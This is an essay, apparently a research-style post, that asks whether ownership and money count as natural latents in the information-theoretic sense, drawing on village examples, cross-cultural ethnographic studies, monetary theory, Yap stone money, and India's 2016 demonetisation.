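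Pooling evidence from many people's conduct works because their mistakes vary while the owner stays the same. Watching one person for a year can work as well if his mistakes are random, but not if he has misunderstood who bought the field, because he will then repeat the same mistake every week. Ownership and money have many witnesses whose conduct can be pooled, but a promise made in private may have none besides the two people who made it.

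It can also hurt mediation. Two groups of 25 may share a good deal besides knowing who owns the field. If everybody is careless on market days, the number of mistakes in one group is a clue to what day it is, and so to the number of mistakes in the other, even for a modeller who already knows the owner. Recording only each group's majority verdict avoids most of this, because the mediation error cannot exceed the uncertainty about a verdict that remains for someone who knows the owner:

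I(X₁; X₂ | S) ≤ H(X₁ | S)

If verdicts are wrong 1.6 times in ten million, the right-hand side is about four millionths of a bit, no matter how closely the two groups' rare mistakes are linked. But the guarantee then covers only models of the verdicts, not models of everything the villagers do.

### Why nothing is exact, and why ownership comes close

The errors never reach zero, however large the groups are. An exact natural latent needs a question that always has the same answer whether we judge by the miller's conduct or the clerk's. Suppose the miller pays Ann. The clerk will probably bill Ann, but may bill Ben by mistake, and the two answers must match in either case. So billing Ann and billing Ben must give the same answer. By the same reasoning, paying Ann and paying Ben must also give the same answer, which leaves only a question whose answer never varies.

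Péter Gács and János Körner worked out in 1973 how much two variables share in this strict sense. The amount depends only on which combinations of values are possible, not on how likely they are. Two identical fair bits share exactly one bit. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a fresh coin toss replaces the second, their mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the part that can be determined with certainty from either one alone falls from 1 bit to nothing. Wentworth and Lorell therefore needed theorems that tolerate errors.

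For some variables even approximate success has a floor. Results from 2026 give exact figures for pairs of Gaussian variables, which follow the bell curve. Suppose two villagers each estimate what Ann's field is worth, and that ρ is the correlation between their estimates. Take the simplest latent that explains all of their agreement. By the stochastic standard, each estimate alone leaves

½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits

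of information about it that only the other estimate can supply. At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.46 bits, and it climbs towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1. Only when the two estimates are identical does it vanish, all at once. A modeller who accepts some mediation error can do better, but at a correlation of 0.9 no latent brings every error below about 0.18 bits, and for nearly identical estimates the floor is about 0.21.

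Pooling villagers into groups fails here because a second group adds more information than a second villager does, even though groups agree more closely. If the true values of fields vary as widely as one villager's errors do, a second villager adds 0.29 bits about a field's value to what the first revealed. With groups of 25, the second group adds 0.49 bits. When groups are large, a second group's evidence nearly halves the variance of the best estimate, and halving the variance adds half a bit however precise the estimate already was.

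The missing half-bit concerns ever smaller sums of money, so a buyer need not worry about it. But it does distinguish a field's value from its owner. A second group can always refine the estimate of the value by another decimal place. The owner is either Ann or Ben, so once the evidence clearly favours Ann there is no finer detail to find, and the remaining doubt shrinks roughly exponentially as the group grows.

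Communities often impose this kind of discreteness on matters of degree. A patient may have mixed feelings about an operation, but the consent form is either signed or not. People grow up gradually, yet a shop may sell beer to anyone who has turned 18. The yes-or-no variable "above 50 °C" failed mediation for a gas because the molecules in each chunk respond to the exact temperature, but shopkeepers can ignore a customer's exact age. If every shop treats 19-year-old and 60-year-old customers the same way, "old enough" explains everything that the shops' decisions have in common, and a single sale reveals it. The practice makes the yes-or-no variable a mediator by getting people to act on nothing else. In reality, exact age still has some effect, since the 19-year-old has to show identification more often.

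Records can meet the conditions exactly. If two clerks copy the register and compare their copies letter by letter until no difference remains, the copies are identical and the errors disappear. Whatever the register lists is then an exact natural latent over the two copies. Real registers may fall short of this, but any community willing to do the checking can use the method.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a different danger, that in a large system the translation guarantee can fail badly even when two modellers' predictions differ only slightly. Its example is a communication line that either delivers a million bits faithfully or outputs a million random ones. One agent is almost sure that the line works, the other is almost sure that it is broken, and each gives the other's opinion a chance of one in 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion. For the first agent the whole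 million-bit message is a natural latent, and for the second the empty latent is, in both cases to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either agent's mind. Two modellers of a million-plot land register could diverge in the same way if they disagreed about whether a second register was a copy of it. If they were modelling a single field with two possible owners, their latents could differ by at most one bit.

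### When everyone copies the steward

The calculation for 25 villagers depended on their mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that they all learn who bought the field from a steward's announcement. The steward is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and each villager still makes a mistake in acting on the announcement 10 per cent of the time.

A group of 25 now reveals the steward's word almost perfectly, with the same four millionths of a bit to spare. It cannot reveal the owner any better than the steward's word does:

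H(S | X₁) ≥ h(0.05) = 0.286 bits

Adding another thousand villagers would not reduce this figure. Mediation fails by about the same amount. A modeller who knows that Ann owns the field can still learn from one group that the steward said "Ben", and so predict that the other group will treat Ben as the owner. The name the steward gave is the variable that meets both conditions.

This is hard to notice from the data alone. The villagers agree with one another more often than they would if they checked for themselves and were sometimes wrong, so a modeller who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would be most confident where confidence was least justified. A better choice of observables helps. Suppose a few dozen people were at the sale and act on what they saw. If one observable is the conduct of the steward's followers and the other is the conduct of these witnesses, the steward's error affects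 only the first, and ownership again explains everything the two have in common. The witnesses' conduct identifies the owner almost perfectly, although the followers' conduct still leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty.

Checking against a common record has the same weakness as listening to a steward. It removes the villagers' individual mistakes, but everyone then shares any mistakes in the record.

Some communities would deny that the steward can be mistaken. If their rule is that a field belongs to the person the steward names, then the announcement makes Ben the owner, and the modeller has recovered ownership after all. The villagers could behave the same way under this rule as under one where the deed decides, as long as nobody challenges an announcement. To tell the rules apart, a modeller would have to see what happens when someone proves that the steward misread the deed. The villagers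 will treat the field differently if the deed decides who owns it, but will tell the complainant that the matter is closed if the steward decides.

### The counterfeit note

Money raises the same problem without a steward. A forger makes a ten-euro note so good that no shopkeeper ever questions it. The baker takes it and gives it to a customer as change, and the customer buys stamps with it. They all act exactly as they would with a genuine note, so an observer can recover from their conduct that people accept the note as money, but not whether it is money.

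Searle relies heavily on collective acceptance, but in *The Construction of Social Reality* he applies it to the general rule, not to each piece of paper. If the rule is that notes from the official press count as money, a note that falls through a crack in the printing-house floor is money even though nobody will ever spend it or think about it. The forgery is not money under that rule, even though everybody accepts it. Searle contrasts this with less formal cases such as a cocktail party, which can hardly take place if none of the guests thinks it is one.

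The philosopher Amie Thomasson sets similar limits on how far a community can be wrong. Its members cannot be wholly wrong about the conditions for being money, because their acceptance establishes those conditions, but they can easily be wrong about whether a given note meets them. On this view, a community has special authority over its practice but much less over its statuses, many of which depend on facts about printing presses, deeds and dates that the community may have got wrong.

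If Searle and Thomasson are right, a perfect description of how people treat a note can still be a wrong description of its status. The natural latent conditions are not sensitive to this. Suppose that one accepted note in ten thousand is an undetected forgery. An observer who sees a shopkeeper accept a note is left with

h(0.0001) ≈ 0.0015 bits

of uncertainty about whether it is genuine, which is far less than the miller left about the owner of the field. The figure is tiny because entropy is an average over all notes, and nearly all notes are genuine. Among the accepted notes, though, the shopkeepers' conduct does nothing at all to separate the forgeries from the rest. A model with a variable for "accepted" and no variable for "genuine" would predict almost every transaction correctly while lacking the concept of a counterfeit.

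The missing distinction does leave traces elsewhere, when forgeries are detected. People refuse clumsy forgeries, while others pass for months until a bank's sorting machine rejects them and the last holder loses ten euros and complains. From enough of these episodes, a modeller could work out that the community's rule concerns where a note came from, not how people have treated it so far. But the modeller could know this rule and still be unable to say, like the baker, whether the note now in the baker's till is genuine.

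### What a measurement would need

Nobody appears to have measured how well any institutional concept satisfies mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an error for only one of their own physical and statistical examples, the coin. Methods exist for estimating what two datasets have in common, but machine-learning researchers have tried them on data such as paired pictures of simple shapes.

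A trial with property looks feasible. The stochastic version of the conditions suggests a test that needs no prior guess about the latent. Researchers look for three observed variables, each of which accounts for all the correlation between the other two. For property, they could take several thousand fields and record whom the neighbours, the grain buyers and the tax office each treat as the owner. If these three variables pass the test, there is a common variable behind them, and the researchers can estimate its errors in bits.

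Mistakes about who owns a field are presumably rare, and mistakes that all three groups share are presumably rarer. A sample of a few hundred fields might contain no shared mistakes, which would make ownership look like a better latent than it is. The researchers would also need to check some of the sales independently, because they can't tell the owner from the person the steward named using the three verdicts alone.

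## What happens when the observer looks at several communities at once?

A trial of this kind would compare fields under one practice. Adding fields from elsewhere would enlarge the sample, but a marker that shows the owner in one village may point to the wrong person in the next. The newcomer at the painted post had this difficulty with a single field. An example with boundary stones extends it to many villages and allows for mistakes.

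### Which side is the stone on?

Suppose every field in a region lies between two farmhouses, one to the west and one to the east, and is equally likely to belong to either. Villagers show who owns a field by setting stones along one edge. In half the villages the stones go on the owner's side, and in the other half they go on the neighbour's side as a warning to keep off. A different villager sets each stone and picks the wrong edge 5 per cent of the time.

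Let S be 0 if the western house owns the field and 1 if the eastern house does. Let R, the village's practice, be 0 for the owner's side and 1 for the far side. Let N be 1 if the villager slips, and X be 0 for a stone on the western edge and 1 for one on the eastern edge. Then

X = S ⊕ R ⊕ N

where ⊕, the *exclusive or* (xor), is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the eastern house owns the field and the village marks the far side, S and R are both 1, and a correctly placed stone is on the western edge.

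For an observer who doesn't know R, a stone is equally likely to be on either edge whoever owns the field:

I(S; X) = 0 bits

An observer who knows R can undo its effect, and then only the villager's mistakes get in the way. With an error rate of a = 0.05,

I(S; X | R) = 1 − h(a) = 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits

More stones at the same field don't help the first observer, just as more red posts didn't help the newcomer. A long row reveals S ⊕ R, the edge the villagers meant to mark, almost perfectly, but it leaves one full bit of uncertainty about S, the owner. The intended edge is a natural latent over two halves of a long row, but the owner fails both conditions. Neither half reveals the owner, and someone who knows the owner but not the practice can still use one half to predict the other. Ownership is redundant only within a community, in the sense that the owner meets both conditions once R,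 the practice, is known, because the owner and the intended edge then determine each other.

Suppose the observer looks at a hundred fields in the same village. Their owners and the village's practice together amount to 101 bits, and long rows of stones supply 100 of them. This leaves two possible maps of the village, in which every field has opposite owners. The observer has 99 of the 100 bits about who owns what and knows, for instance, whether two fields belong to houses on the same side, but can't name the owner of a single field. The choice between the maps matters because using the wrong one would send every tax bill to the wrong house. The stones in the next village don't help, since that village may follow the opposite practice.

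### The harvest as a key

Now suppose that the observer can also see who takes the barley. In every village the owner takes it 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise a tenant from the house opposite does. Write Y for the house that takes the harvest and M for the exceptions:

Y = S ⊕ M

One harvest gives 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits about the owner, which is much less than a villager gets from one stone. Its value lies in the comparison with the stone:

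X ⊕ Y = R ⊕ N ⊕ M

The result of the comparison depends only on the practice and two sources of error, not on who the owner is. It identifies the practice correctly when neither error occurs or when both do, which is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77 per cent of the time. If the observer compares one stone with one harvest at each of 25 fields and goes with the majority, they will get the practice wrong in about 0.15 per cent of villages. The observer can then read every other stone in the village, including those on fields where nobody has watched a harvest.

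| What the observer sees at one field | Bits about the owner, practice unknown | Bits about the owner, practice known |
|---|---|---|
| One stone | 0 | 0.71 |
| A long row of stones | 0 | nearly 1 |
| One harvest | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| One stone and one harvest | 0.28 | 0.77 |

A poor clue that means the same thing everywhere can therefore help the observer interpret a good one whose meaning is local. But the harvest must not have a local code of its own. Suppose that in half the villages, chosen independently of the stone rule, owners customarily let their fields to the house opposite. The harvest then carries an unknown flip Q, and comparing it with the stones reveals only R ⊕ Q. Reversing all the owners along with both practices would produce the same stones and harvests, so no amount of either would show who owns the land. Something in the data must be related to ownership in the same way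 in every village, or at least in most of them.

### What pooling can hide

Suppose that a researcher pools the data from all the villages and deletes the villages' names. For simplicity, assume that each field has enough stones and enough years of harvests that mistakes no longer matter. Within any one village, the stones and the harvests share exactly one bit of information, and the owner explains it. In the pooled data they share no information, because the stones are on the harvester's side in half the cases and on the opposite side in the rest. A constant is then an exact natural latent, and a model without owners predicts the relationship between stones and harvests as well as any model could.

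The result depends on the mix. If a share α of the villages mark the owner's side, the stones and the harvests in the pooled file share

1 − h(α) bits

which is 0.03 bits at 60:40, 0.53 bits at 90:10, and the full bit when every village follows the same practice.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, asked when a latent found in a mixture is also natural in each of its components. They wanted to know what makes the redness of a marker pen the same as the redness of a car. In their theorem, a latent is a rule for inferring Λ from the observables, and the same rule applies to every component. If the latent's errors stay within ε however the modeller weights the components, then they stay within ε in each component. The proof takes one line, because the modeller may give a single component all the weight. Wentworth and Lorell call this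 version trivial, but it is what a student of many societies needs. Its condition correctly rules out the constant latent for the stone villages, which has no error when the weights are 50:50 but leaves one bit unexplained when they are 100:0.

Redundancy also has a bound that requires no reweighting. The pooled error is at least the weighted average of the components' errors, and none of those can be negative, so for a component j with weight αⱼ

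εⱼ ≤ ε / αⱼ

If 60 societies have equal weight, a pooled error of 0.001 bits means that the error in each is at most 0.06 bits. If a society supplies only one ten-thousandth of the data, the same pooled error means only that the society's error is at most 10 bits. That bound is useless for a yes-or-no matter, which carries at most 1 bit of information.

Wentworth and Lorell give the same bound for mediation if the error is level at the current weights, meaning that a very small change in the weights makes no first-order difference to the error. The stone villages are a counterexample. The pooled mediation error of the constant latent is 1 − h(α), which is both zero and level at 50:50. The bound therefore implies zero error in every village, but the error in each is one bit. The proof fails at a step that needs each component's log-probabilities averaged under that same component, because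 it has only their averages under one fixed component. For mediation, then, researchers can't rely on adjusting the weights slightly. They have to try very different weights or, better, test each society separately.

The theorem doesn't work in reverse either. Take the rule "the owner is whoever usually takes the harvest". In each village, this rule gives a natural latent over the stones and the harvests, because the stones there determine who harvests. In the 50:50 pool, it fails redundancy by one bit. So a researcher who finds no ownership variable in pooled data can't conclude that the villages have no owners.

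A reader commenting on *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proposed a use for its theorem. If a collection of pictures is 99 per cent red cars and 1 per cent red apples, the reader argued, its best latent is more or less "car", but requiring one latent to work at any ratio of cars to apples should remove everything specific to either and leave redness. The reader suspected some disconnect between this proposal and the post. One difficulty is that the theorem needs the same observables in every component, and a car and an apple share no parts until somebody decides which patches correspond. Euros and shells raise the same difficulty. Before pooling them, a researcher has to describe both in shared terms, such as "the seller hands over food in exchange for it", and choosing those terms is already part of the translation.

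Pooling can also hide a component that has almost no weight, as the million-bit line in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* illustrates. The agent who is nearly sure that the line is broken can leave the message out of the model at a cost of only

10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000000009 bits

The error is this small because it is an average over all cases, and the million bits add to it only in the one case in a quadrillion where the line works.

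The numbers needn't be so extreme for societies. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 villages, each with two books of a thousand yes-or-no entries. In one village the second book is a copy of the first, and in every other village the two are unrelated. A model that treats all the books as unrelated misses only about 0.1 bits per village on average, but it misses a thousand bits in the village with the copy. A model can therefore score very well on pooled data, including the text from many cultures that companies use to train language models, and still miss nearly everything peculiar to a small society.

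This example is less worrying because a modeller who opens the two books in the unusual village will soon notice that they match. Each matching entry doubles the odds that one book is a copy of the other, so fourteen in a row make copying more likely than not, even from a starting chance of one in 10,000. The modeller goes wrong only by choosing a set of latents for the whole pool and then not looking at the village. Keeping the villages' names in the file is a simple precaution that, with 60 societies, takes less than six bits per name.

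### One role, many fillers

If the proportions of societies in the pool can change freely, neither the euro nor the squirrel pelt can be the latent that survives. But people may use euros and pelts for the same purpose. The *role* is the function money serves in any society that has it, and the *filler* is whatever serves that function in a particular society.

Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, draws this distinction in metaphysical terms. Money is a universal, something that can have many instances, including both single coins and whole currencies such as the euro. It consists of causal powers, which economists call its functions. People can use it to buy things, settle debts, store value and state prices. Other institutions, such as markets, taxes, banks and property, sustain these powers.

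What coins and notes look like depends on the currency. The Dutch once had denominations of 1, 2.5, 10 and 25 guilders, and now use 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 euros. Mäki contrasts this with gold, whose atomic structure comes with much the same colour and softness everywhere. The link between being money and looking a certain way is far looser, and varies by country and century. A traveller who recognises money by its appearance has to relearn the code at the border, as the observer in the stone villages does with R.

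In Lewis's definition, a convention must have an alternative that would have worked just as well. Mäki argues that currencies nearly meet this requirement but money does not, because it is not arbitrary that money serves as a means of payment. He also doubts that a society could lose money just by ceasing to believe in it. A currency can collapse, or a government can replace it, as the Netherlands did with the guilder. But money is too entangled with the rest of the economy to disappear alone, and people who still had wages to collect and taxes to pay would presumably find something else to use as money.

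We might recognise the role of money by the rule "sellers who have no use for the thing accept it anyway, because they expect to pass it on". In a town where everyone uses euros, we could apply this rule to the bakers or the plumbers and get the same answer. It would work equally well among people who paid in pelts, because it doesn't specify what the money is made of. It is therefore a good candidate for a latent that stays natural at any mix of societies. The rule "a printed note with a 10 on it" fails once the mix includes people who pay in something else.

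If we define money as whatever has the four powers, then every society with money has something with the four powers by definition, and we learn nothing about societies. A useful latent has to support predictions, so an object's having one of the powers should be good evidence that it has the others. Economists disagree about which powers are essential, and Mäki takes no side. Walter Newlyn identified money by its use in exchange, while John Hicks thought that measuring value and making payments were distinctive of money and that storing value was not.

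Money's powers do not always occur together. Where inflation is high, a tenant may pay rent in local notes, at a figure the landlord sets in dollars, and keep any savings in dollars too. British tailors and horse dealers kept quoting prices in guineas long after the guinea coin went out of use. If such cases are common, the variable that societies share will be narrower than Mäki's bundle of powers. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* previews a similar result for variables that follow the bell curve. When two observers see many features of an object, the best concept for them to share keeps the features on which their views overlap strongly and drops the rest one at a time. If societies behave similarly, a concept of money that covers all of them might keep payment and lose the storage of value altogether, rather than gradually blur both.

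A further objection, from Cristian Frasser and Gabriel Guzmán, is that money has no sharp boundary, because some things are easier to pay with than others. Mäki replies that this may be true of currencies and coins without being true of the universal. That may be enough for metaphysics, but a modeller observes only the currencies and coins. In a prison where guards and inmates both trade in cigarettes, someone who knows only that cigarettes "are money" can still learn from one group how readily the other will accept them. The yes-or-no variable then fails mediation, as "above 50 °C" did for the gas. An official currency avoids much of this trouble because shops accept it at face value, regardless of how popular it is.

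### Does the role pick out a natural kind?

Ice cubes can't be money because they melt, and leaves can't because anyone can pick them up. Grain keeps better than turnips and is easier to measure out, and metal keeps better than grain. These facts led people in many places to settle on metal without copying one another's laws. One might conclude that money, like gold, is a natural kind, a class that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it.

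But money isn't always metal. Paper burns, yet it works as money where forgery is difficult and the tax office accepts it. An entry in a bank's computer also works, though it has no weight, colour or hardness. The properties money needs also depend on the institutions around it. Portability matters a great deal to a pedlar but not to someone making a bank transfer. People can keep and transfer all these forms of money and can't easily multiply them, but these shared features describe the role of money rather than a kind of material. A chemist who knew everything about the materials could therefore rule out some, such as ice, but couldn't tell which of the others a particular community uses as money.

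This counts against money being a natural kind of stuff, but not against its role being a natural latent. Batteries may contain lithium, lead or zinc, and no chemical formula covers them all, yet the fact that a battery is flat explains why a torch and a radio both fail when we put it in each. Neither mediation nor redundancy depends on what the thing is made of, or on whether it existed before people had a concept of it. Unlike batteries, money depends on what people expect of one another, but those expectations leave traces that an observer can compare across societies.

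### Property in sixty societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) provides evidence about property from many societies. It tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. One solution is to respect prior possession, as the herders did when the latecomer stayed away. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard such respect as good.

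The three anthropologists searched the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, using a standard sample of 60 societies from six world regions. For each society, the archive has at least 1,200 pages and the work of a trained ethnographer who stayed for more than a year. The searches produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of them read each paragraph for signs that people approved or disapproved of any of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The coders agreed most about property, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled the remaining differences by discussion.

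They found 219 paragraphs containing a moral judgement on respect for other people's property, and the judgement was favourable in 218 of them. The favourable paragraphs came from 54 of the 60 societies. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer wrote that people admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs on Chuuk contain favourable judgements of respect for property.

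These results suggest that an observer could find out whose a thing is by watching whom people blame for taking it, instead of watching the harvest. If people nearly everywhere blame thieves, blame has the stable connection to ownership that the stones lacked, and it can help an outsider interpret the local markers. It could mislead on Chuuk, where an outsider who saw a man admired for openly walking off with a canoe might take him for its owner. But the admiration makes sense only if the canoe belongs to someone else, so the people of Chuuk recognize the role of owner even when they applaud a thief.

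The evidence is weaker than 218 to 1 makes it look. Coders counted any paragraph that mentioned "property rights" as approving, but an ethnographer might use that phrase without having asked how anyone felt about theft. The paragraphs were also written in the ethnographers' own terms. Someone who had lived in the society for a year had already worked out which conduct amounted to owning and stealing and described it for readers elsewhere, so the coders never had to interpret local signs of ownership, such as a boundary stone, themselves. The study supports the claim that trained outsiders keep finding a use for the concept of property, which is encouraging for translation, but it provides little evidence about how much local knowledge they needed first.

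The six societies with no approving paragraph aren't counterexamples, since the archive may not cover the subject. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs, with a correlation of 0.43. But societies with no approving paragraph could also include exceptions. If about 5 per cent of the world's societies disapproved of respecting property, even a random and independent sample of 54 would have a one-in-twenty chance of including none of them. The researchers chose the sample to limit copying between neighbouring societies, and they accept that some copying remains. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in divine punishment in 15 cultures, lists further weaknesses of research on coded ethnographies, including systematically missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

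In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom was unsure what finding would refute its theory. Curry and colleagues, for example, explain the Chuuk paragraph as a case in which one cooperative value, the display of toughness, overrode another. The theory has seven values to draw on, so it can explain many exceptions this way. Bloom's doubt matters less for the narrower question of whether a concept of property is useful in most societies, because the answer doesn't depend on why people respect possession.

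Curry and colleagues also cite an older set of codes that records private property in only 70 of 84 cultures, which limits how much the societies can be said to share. The two findings are compatible, because people can condemn the theft of a cooking pot and still have no private land. The 60 societies also seemed to vary considerably in whether men, women, children or chiefs could own things, and in whether they could own land, movable goods or other people. Curry and colleagues didn't code for these differences, and they say that any narrower category would have turned up less often. An outsider who sees villagers scold a boy for taking a goat can be fairly confident that the goat belongs to someone, but would have to know the village's practice to tell whether it belongs to the woman who herds it, her husband or the chief.

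## Where are money and ownership recorded, and what happens when the records fail?

A stranger who wants to know who owns a goat can see who keeps it, ask the neighbours, or look for a written record. As long as all three point to the same person, nobody has to decide which one ownership depends on. Similarly, a banknote has a printed design, a law makes it legal tender, and shopkeepers expect other people to accept it. Each of these is a *copy* of the goat's or banknote's status, because someone who knows the practice could infer the status from it. The copies nearly always agree, but occasionally one changes while the others stay the same, and we can then see which one the status follows.

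### Money as a substitute for memory

The economist Narayana Kocherlakota (1996) argued in *Money is Memory* that money is a crude record of who has helped whom. He defines money as an object in fixed supply that nobody can consume or use to make anything, and memory as a person's knowledge of the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or through others. He assumes that nobody can bind themselves in advance, so people keep an arrangement going only if it suits them at the time. Under these assumptions, he proved that people with memory can achieve any distribution of goods that they could achieve with money. In some settings, memory also allows distributions that money doesn't.

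The lecture notes *Money Is Memory* (Dentler 2026) work through the result in a small model. French people make wine and want cigarettes, Swedes make paper and want wine, and Greeks make cigarettes and want paper. They meet in random pairs, and no two of them want each other's product, so barter is impossible. A person loses ε by making a good and gains 1 by getting the good they want. People value the next round at β times the present one. Half of them start with a banknote, nobody can hold more than one, and nobody can produce while holding one.

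A note-holder can buy if she meets someone who makes what she wants (a chance of 1/3) and who has no note (1/2), so her chance in each round is 1/6. Write V₁ for the lifetime value of having a note and V₀ for the value of having none:

V₁ = ⅙(1 + βV₀) + ⅚βV₁

V₀ = ⅙(−ε + βV₁) + ⅚βV₀

A producer will work for a note if the gain from holding it next round covers the cost, β(V₁ − V₀) ≥ ε. Subtracting one equation from the other gives V₁ − V₀ = (1 + ε)/(6 − 4β), so the condition becomes

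β ≥ 6ε / (1 + 5ε)

At a cost of 0.2, people must value the next round at 0.6 or more of the present one.

We can now replace the notes with a complete history of who gave what to whom, visible to everyone. We label the people who had notes "good" and the rest "bad". When a bad person meets a good one who wants her product, she makes it and gives it to him, and the two swap labels. Each label follows from the history, so nobody has to carry anything. The effort and rewards are the same as before, so anyone who would have worked for a note will work for the label.

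The full history also supports a better rule, under which everyone gives whenever a partner wants their product and a refusal ends all giving. This rule works with a β as low as 3ε/(1 + 2ε), or 0.43 for the same ε. It also produces more trade, because with notes a suitable pair can trade only if the buyer has a note and the seller doesn't, which is true a quarter of the time. If β is 0.7, the average lifetime value is 0.22 with notes and 0.89 with the history, exactly four times as much. Dentler points out that the limit of one note per person is a simplification in the model, not a feature of money.

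In this model, a note reduces its holder's whole past to one bit, which records whether she is owed a good. The note is the only copy of that bit. If Ann drops a ten-euro note down a well, she loses her claim, even if all her neighbours saw it fall. The practice of accepting euros, by contrast, has millions of copies, because everyone who sells anything knows about it.

### Tokens against a public record

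If money is only a form of memory, a public record should work at least as well. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Money is more than memory*, tested this with 456 participants at two American universities, who played in groups of eight. In each round, half the group could help an anonymous partner. Helping gave the partner 20 points and the helper none, while refusing left the partner with 4 and the refuser with 6. The roles then swapped, and partners changed at random.

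Some groups played without tokens or a public record. Others had four worthless tokens, which players could offer in return for help. A third set had a public record of each player's balance, which rose by one when the player gave help and fell by one when the player received it. Players could see whether a partner's balance was above zero, but not the exact figure.

| | First-time players, last game | Experienced players, last game |
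|---|---|---|
| No tokens or record | 47% helped | 29% helped |
| Public record | 60% | 55% |
| Tokens | 72% | 95% |

The tokens worked better because players could run out of them. Producers refused to help 72 per cent of partners who had no token. With the record, a player who never helped anyone could build up an increasingly negative balance and still receive help, because helping raised the helper's balance whoever the partner was. Players who habitually refused to help earned the most under the record and the least with tokens. When Bigoni and colleagues let players create tokens at will, players helped each other less than under the record.

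This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what people could achieve, because full cooperation was achievable in every version of the game. The record also contained much less information than Kocherlakota's memory, because full histories would have allowed players to recognise one another. But the experiment shows that two records with nearly the same content can lead people to behave differently. A token can't be in two places at once, and nobody can hold fewer than zero tokens, whereas a number in a ledger can fall without limit unless a rule stops it.

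### Stones that stay where they are

The islanders of Yap, in Micronesia, used large stone disks called *rai* or *fei* as money. According to Science News, travellers who brought new disks home presented them at a public gathering, where everyone heard which person or clan owned each one. A local chief inspected the disks, and their value depended on their size, shape and stone, and on the dangers of the voyage. An owner could give a disk away at a wedding or use it to secure a political ally.

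Some of the stone disks were too big to move conveniently. When one was sold, the new owner accepted a bare acknowledgement of ownership and left the disk, unmarked, on the previous owner's land. An outsider who assumed that people own the stones in their yards would therefore be wrong about such a stone after its first sale.

*The Island of Stone Money* (*The Economic Journal*, 1915) describes the best-known case. A family's stone disk had sunk in a storm on the way home. Two or three generations later, everyone still accepted that the family was rich, although nobody alive had seen the stone. The only remaining record of the family's wealth was in people's memories.

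A sale on Yap changed the islanders' knowledge of who owned a stone disk, and ownership depended on that knowledge, while the stone itself stayed the same and did not move. This is close to Kocherlakota's economy without notes, though the islanders had to remember only who owned each disk, not everything anyone had ever done. Dozens of people could say who owned a disk, whereas the owner of a dropped banknote lacks that many witnesses.

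The sunken disk is a weaker case than it looks, because later generations' only source for its size was the crew who lost it. If the crew exaggerated, the whole island would have repeated the exaggeration, much as the villagers repeated the steward's mistake.

### Notes cancelled overnight

At 8.15 pm on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister announced on television that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, worth about $7.50 and $15, would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86 per cent of the country's cash by value. The government had kept the plan secret, so few replacement notes were ready, and the amount of usable cash fell by 75 per cent overnight.

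Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Cash and the Economy*, measured the effects. New notes reached some districts much sooner than others, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with local business. In December the median district had 42 per cent of its former cash. They compared a district near the bottom of the range with one near the top, which had replaced about 50 percentage points more of its cash. Employment in the worse-off district fell by about 4 per cent relative to the other. Satellite data showed that its lights at night dimmed by an amount that implies a similar loss of output. For India as a whole, they estimate that economic activity in November and December was at least 3 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The effect faded over the next few months as new notes arrived.

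People kept their savings. They could pay old notes into a bank until the end of December, and they returned about 99 per cent of them, although many observers had expected owners of untaxed cash to stay away. Bank deposits rose as cash disappeared, and interest rates hardly moved. The records of who owned what were intact, but people had lost the kind they could use for everyday purchases, such as buying vegetables.

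People replaced cash with electronic payments where they could. Between October and December, payments by e-wallet, a kind of prepaid account on a phone, grew about 38 per cent more in the worse-off district than in the other, and payments at card terminals about 49 per cent more. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues connect this to Kocherlakota's result that any record of transactions can stand in for money. Output fell far less than cash did, so these substitutes evidently made up for much of the missing cash, but customers couldn't use an e-wallet at a grocer who didn't have one.

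The old notes also stopped being valid for different uses at different times. For a while people could still use them to pay utility bills and buy train tickets, so a 500-rupee note worked as money at a station but not at a market. The central bank issued 21 announcements of rule changes in November alone. A modeller could have described the notes' status well with a yes-or-no variable for "is money" on 7 November, but would have needed more detail two weeks later.

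The Indian notes were physically the same before and after midnight, so their status as money didn't depend on the paper and ink. We can't tell from this case whether it depended on the law or on people's expectations, because the broadcast changed both at once. A shopkeeper who refused an old note the next morning might have been obeying the government, or might have doubted that the wholesaler would take it.

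### A currency without a government

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Kurdish north of Iraq was outside Saddam Hussein's control. In May 1993 Iraq's central bank gave citizens three weeks to exchange the 25-dinar note, then the largest in circulation, for a new one printed in Iraq. People in the north, who held about five-sevenths of the old notes, had no chance to exchange them and went on using them.

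*The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (2004), a lecture by Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, reports that the northerners called their notes "Swiss" dinars because the printing plates came from Switzerland. For ten years no government or central bank backed these notes, and no law made them legal tender. The Kurdish authorities didn't claim them either, and their prime minister said in 2003, "We don't have our own currency."

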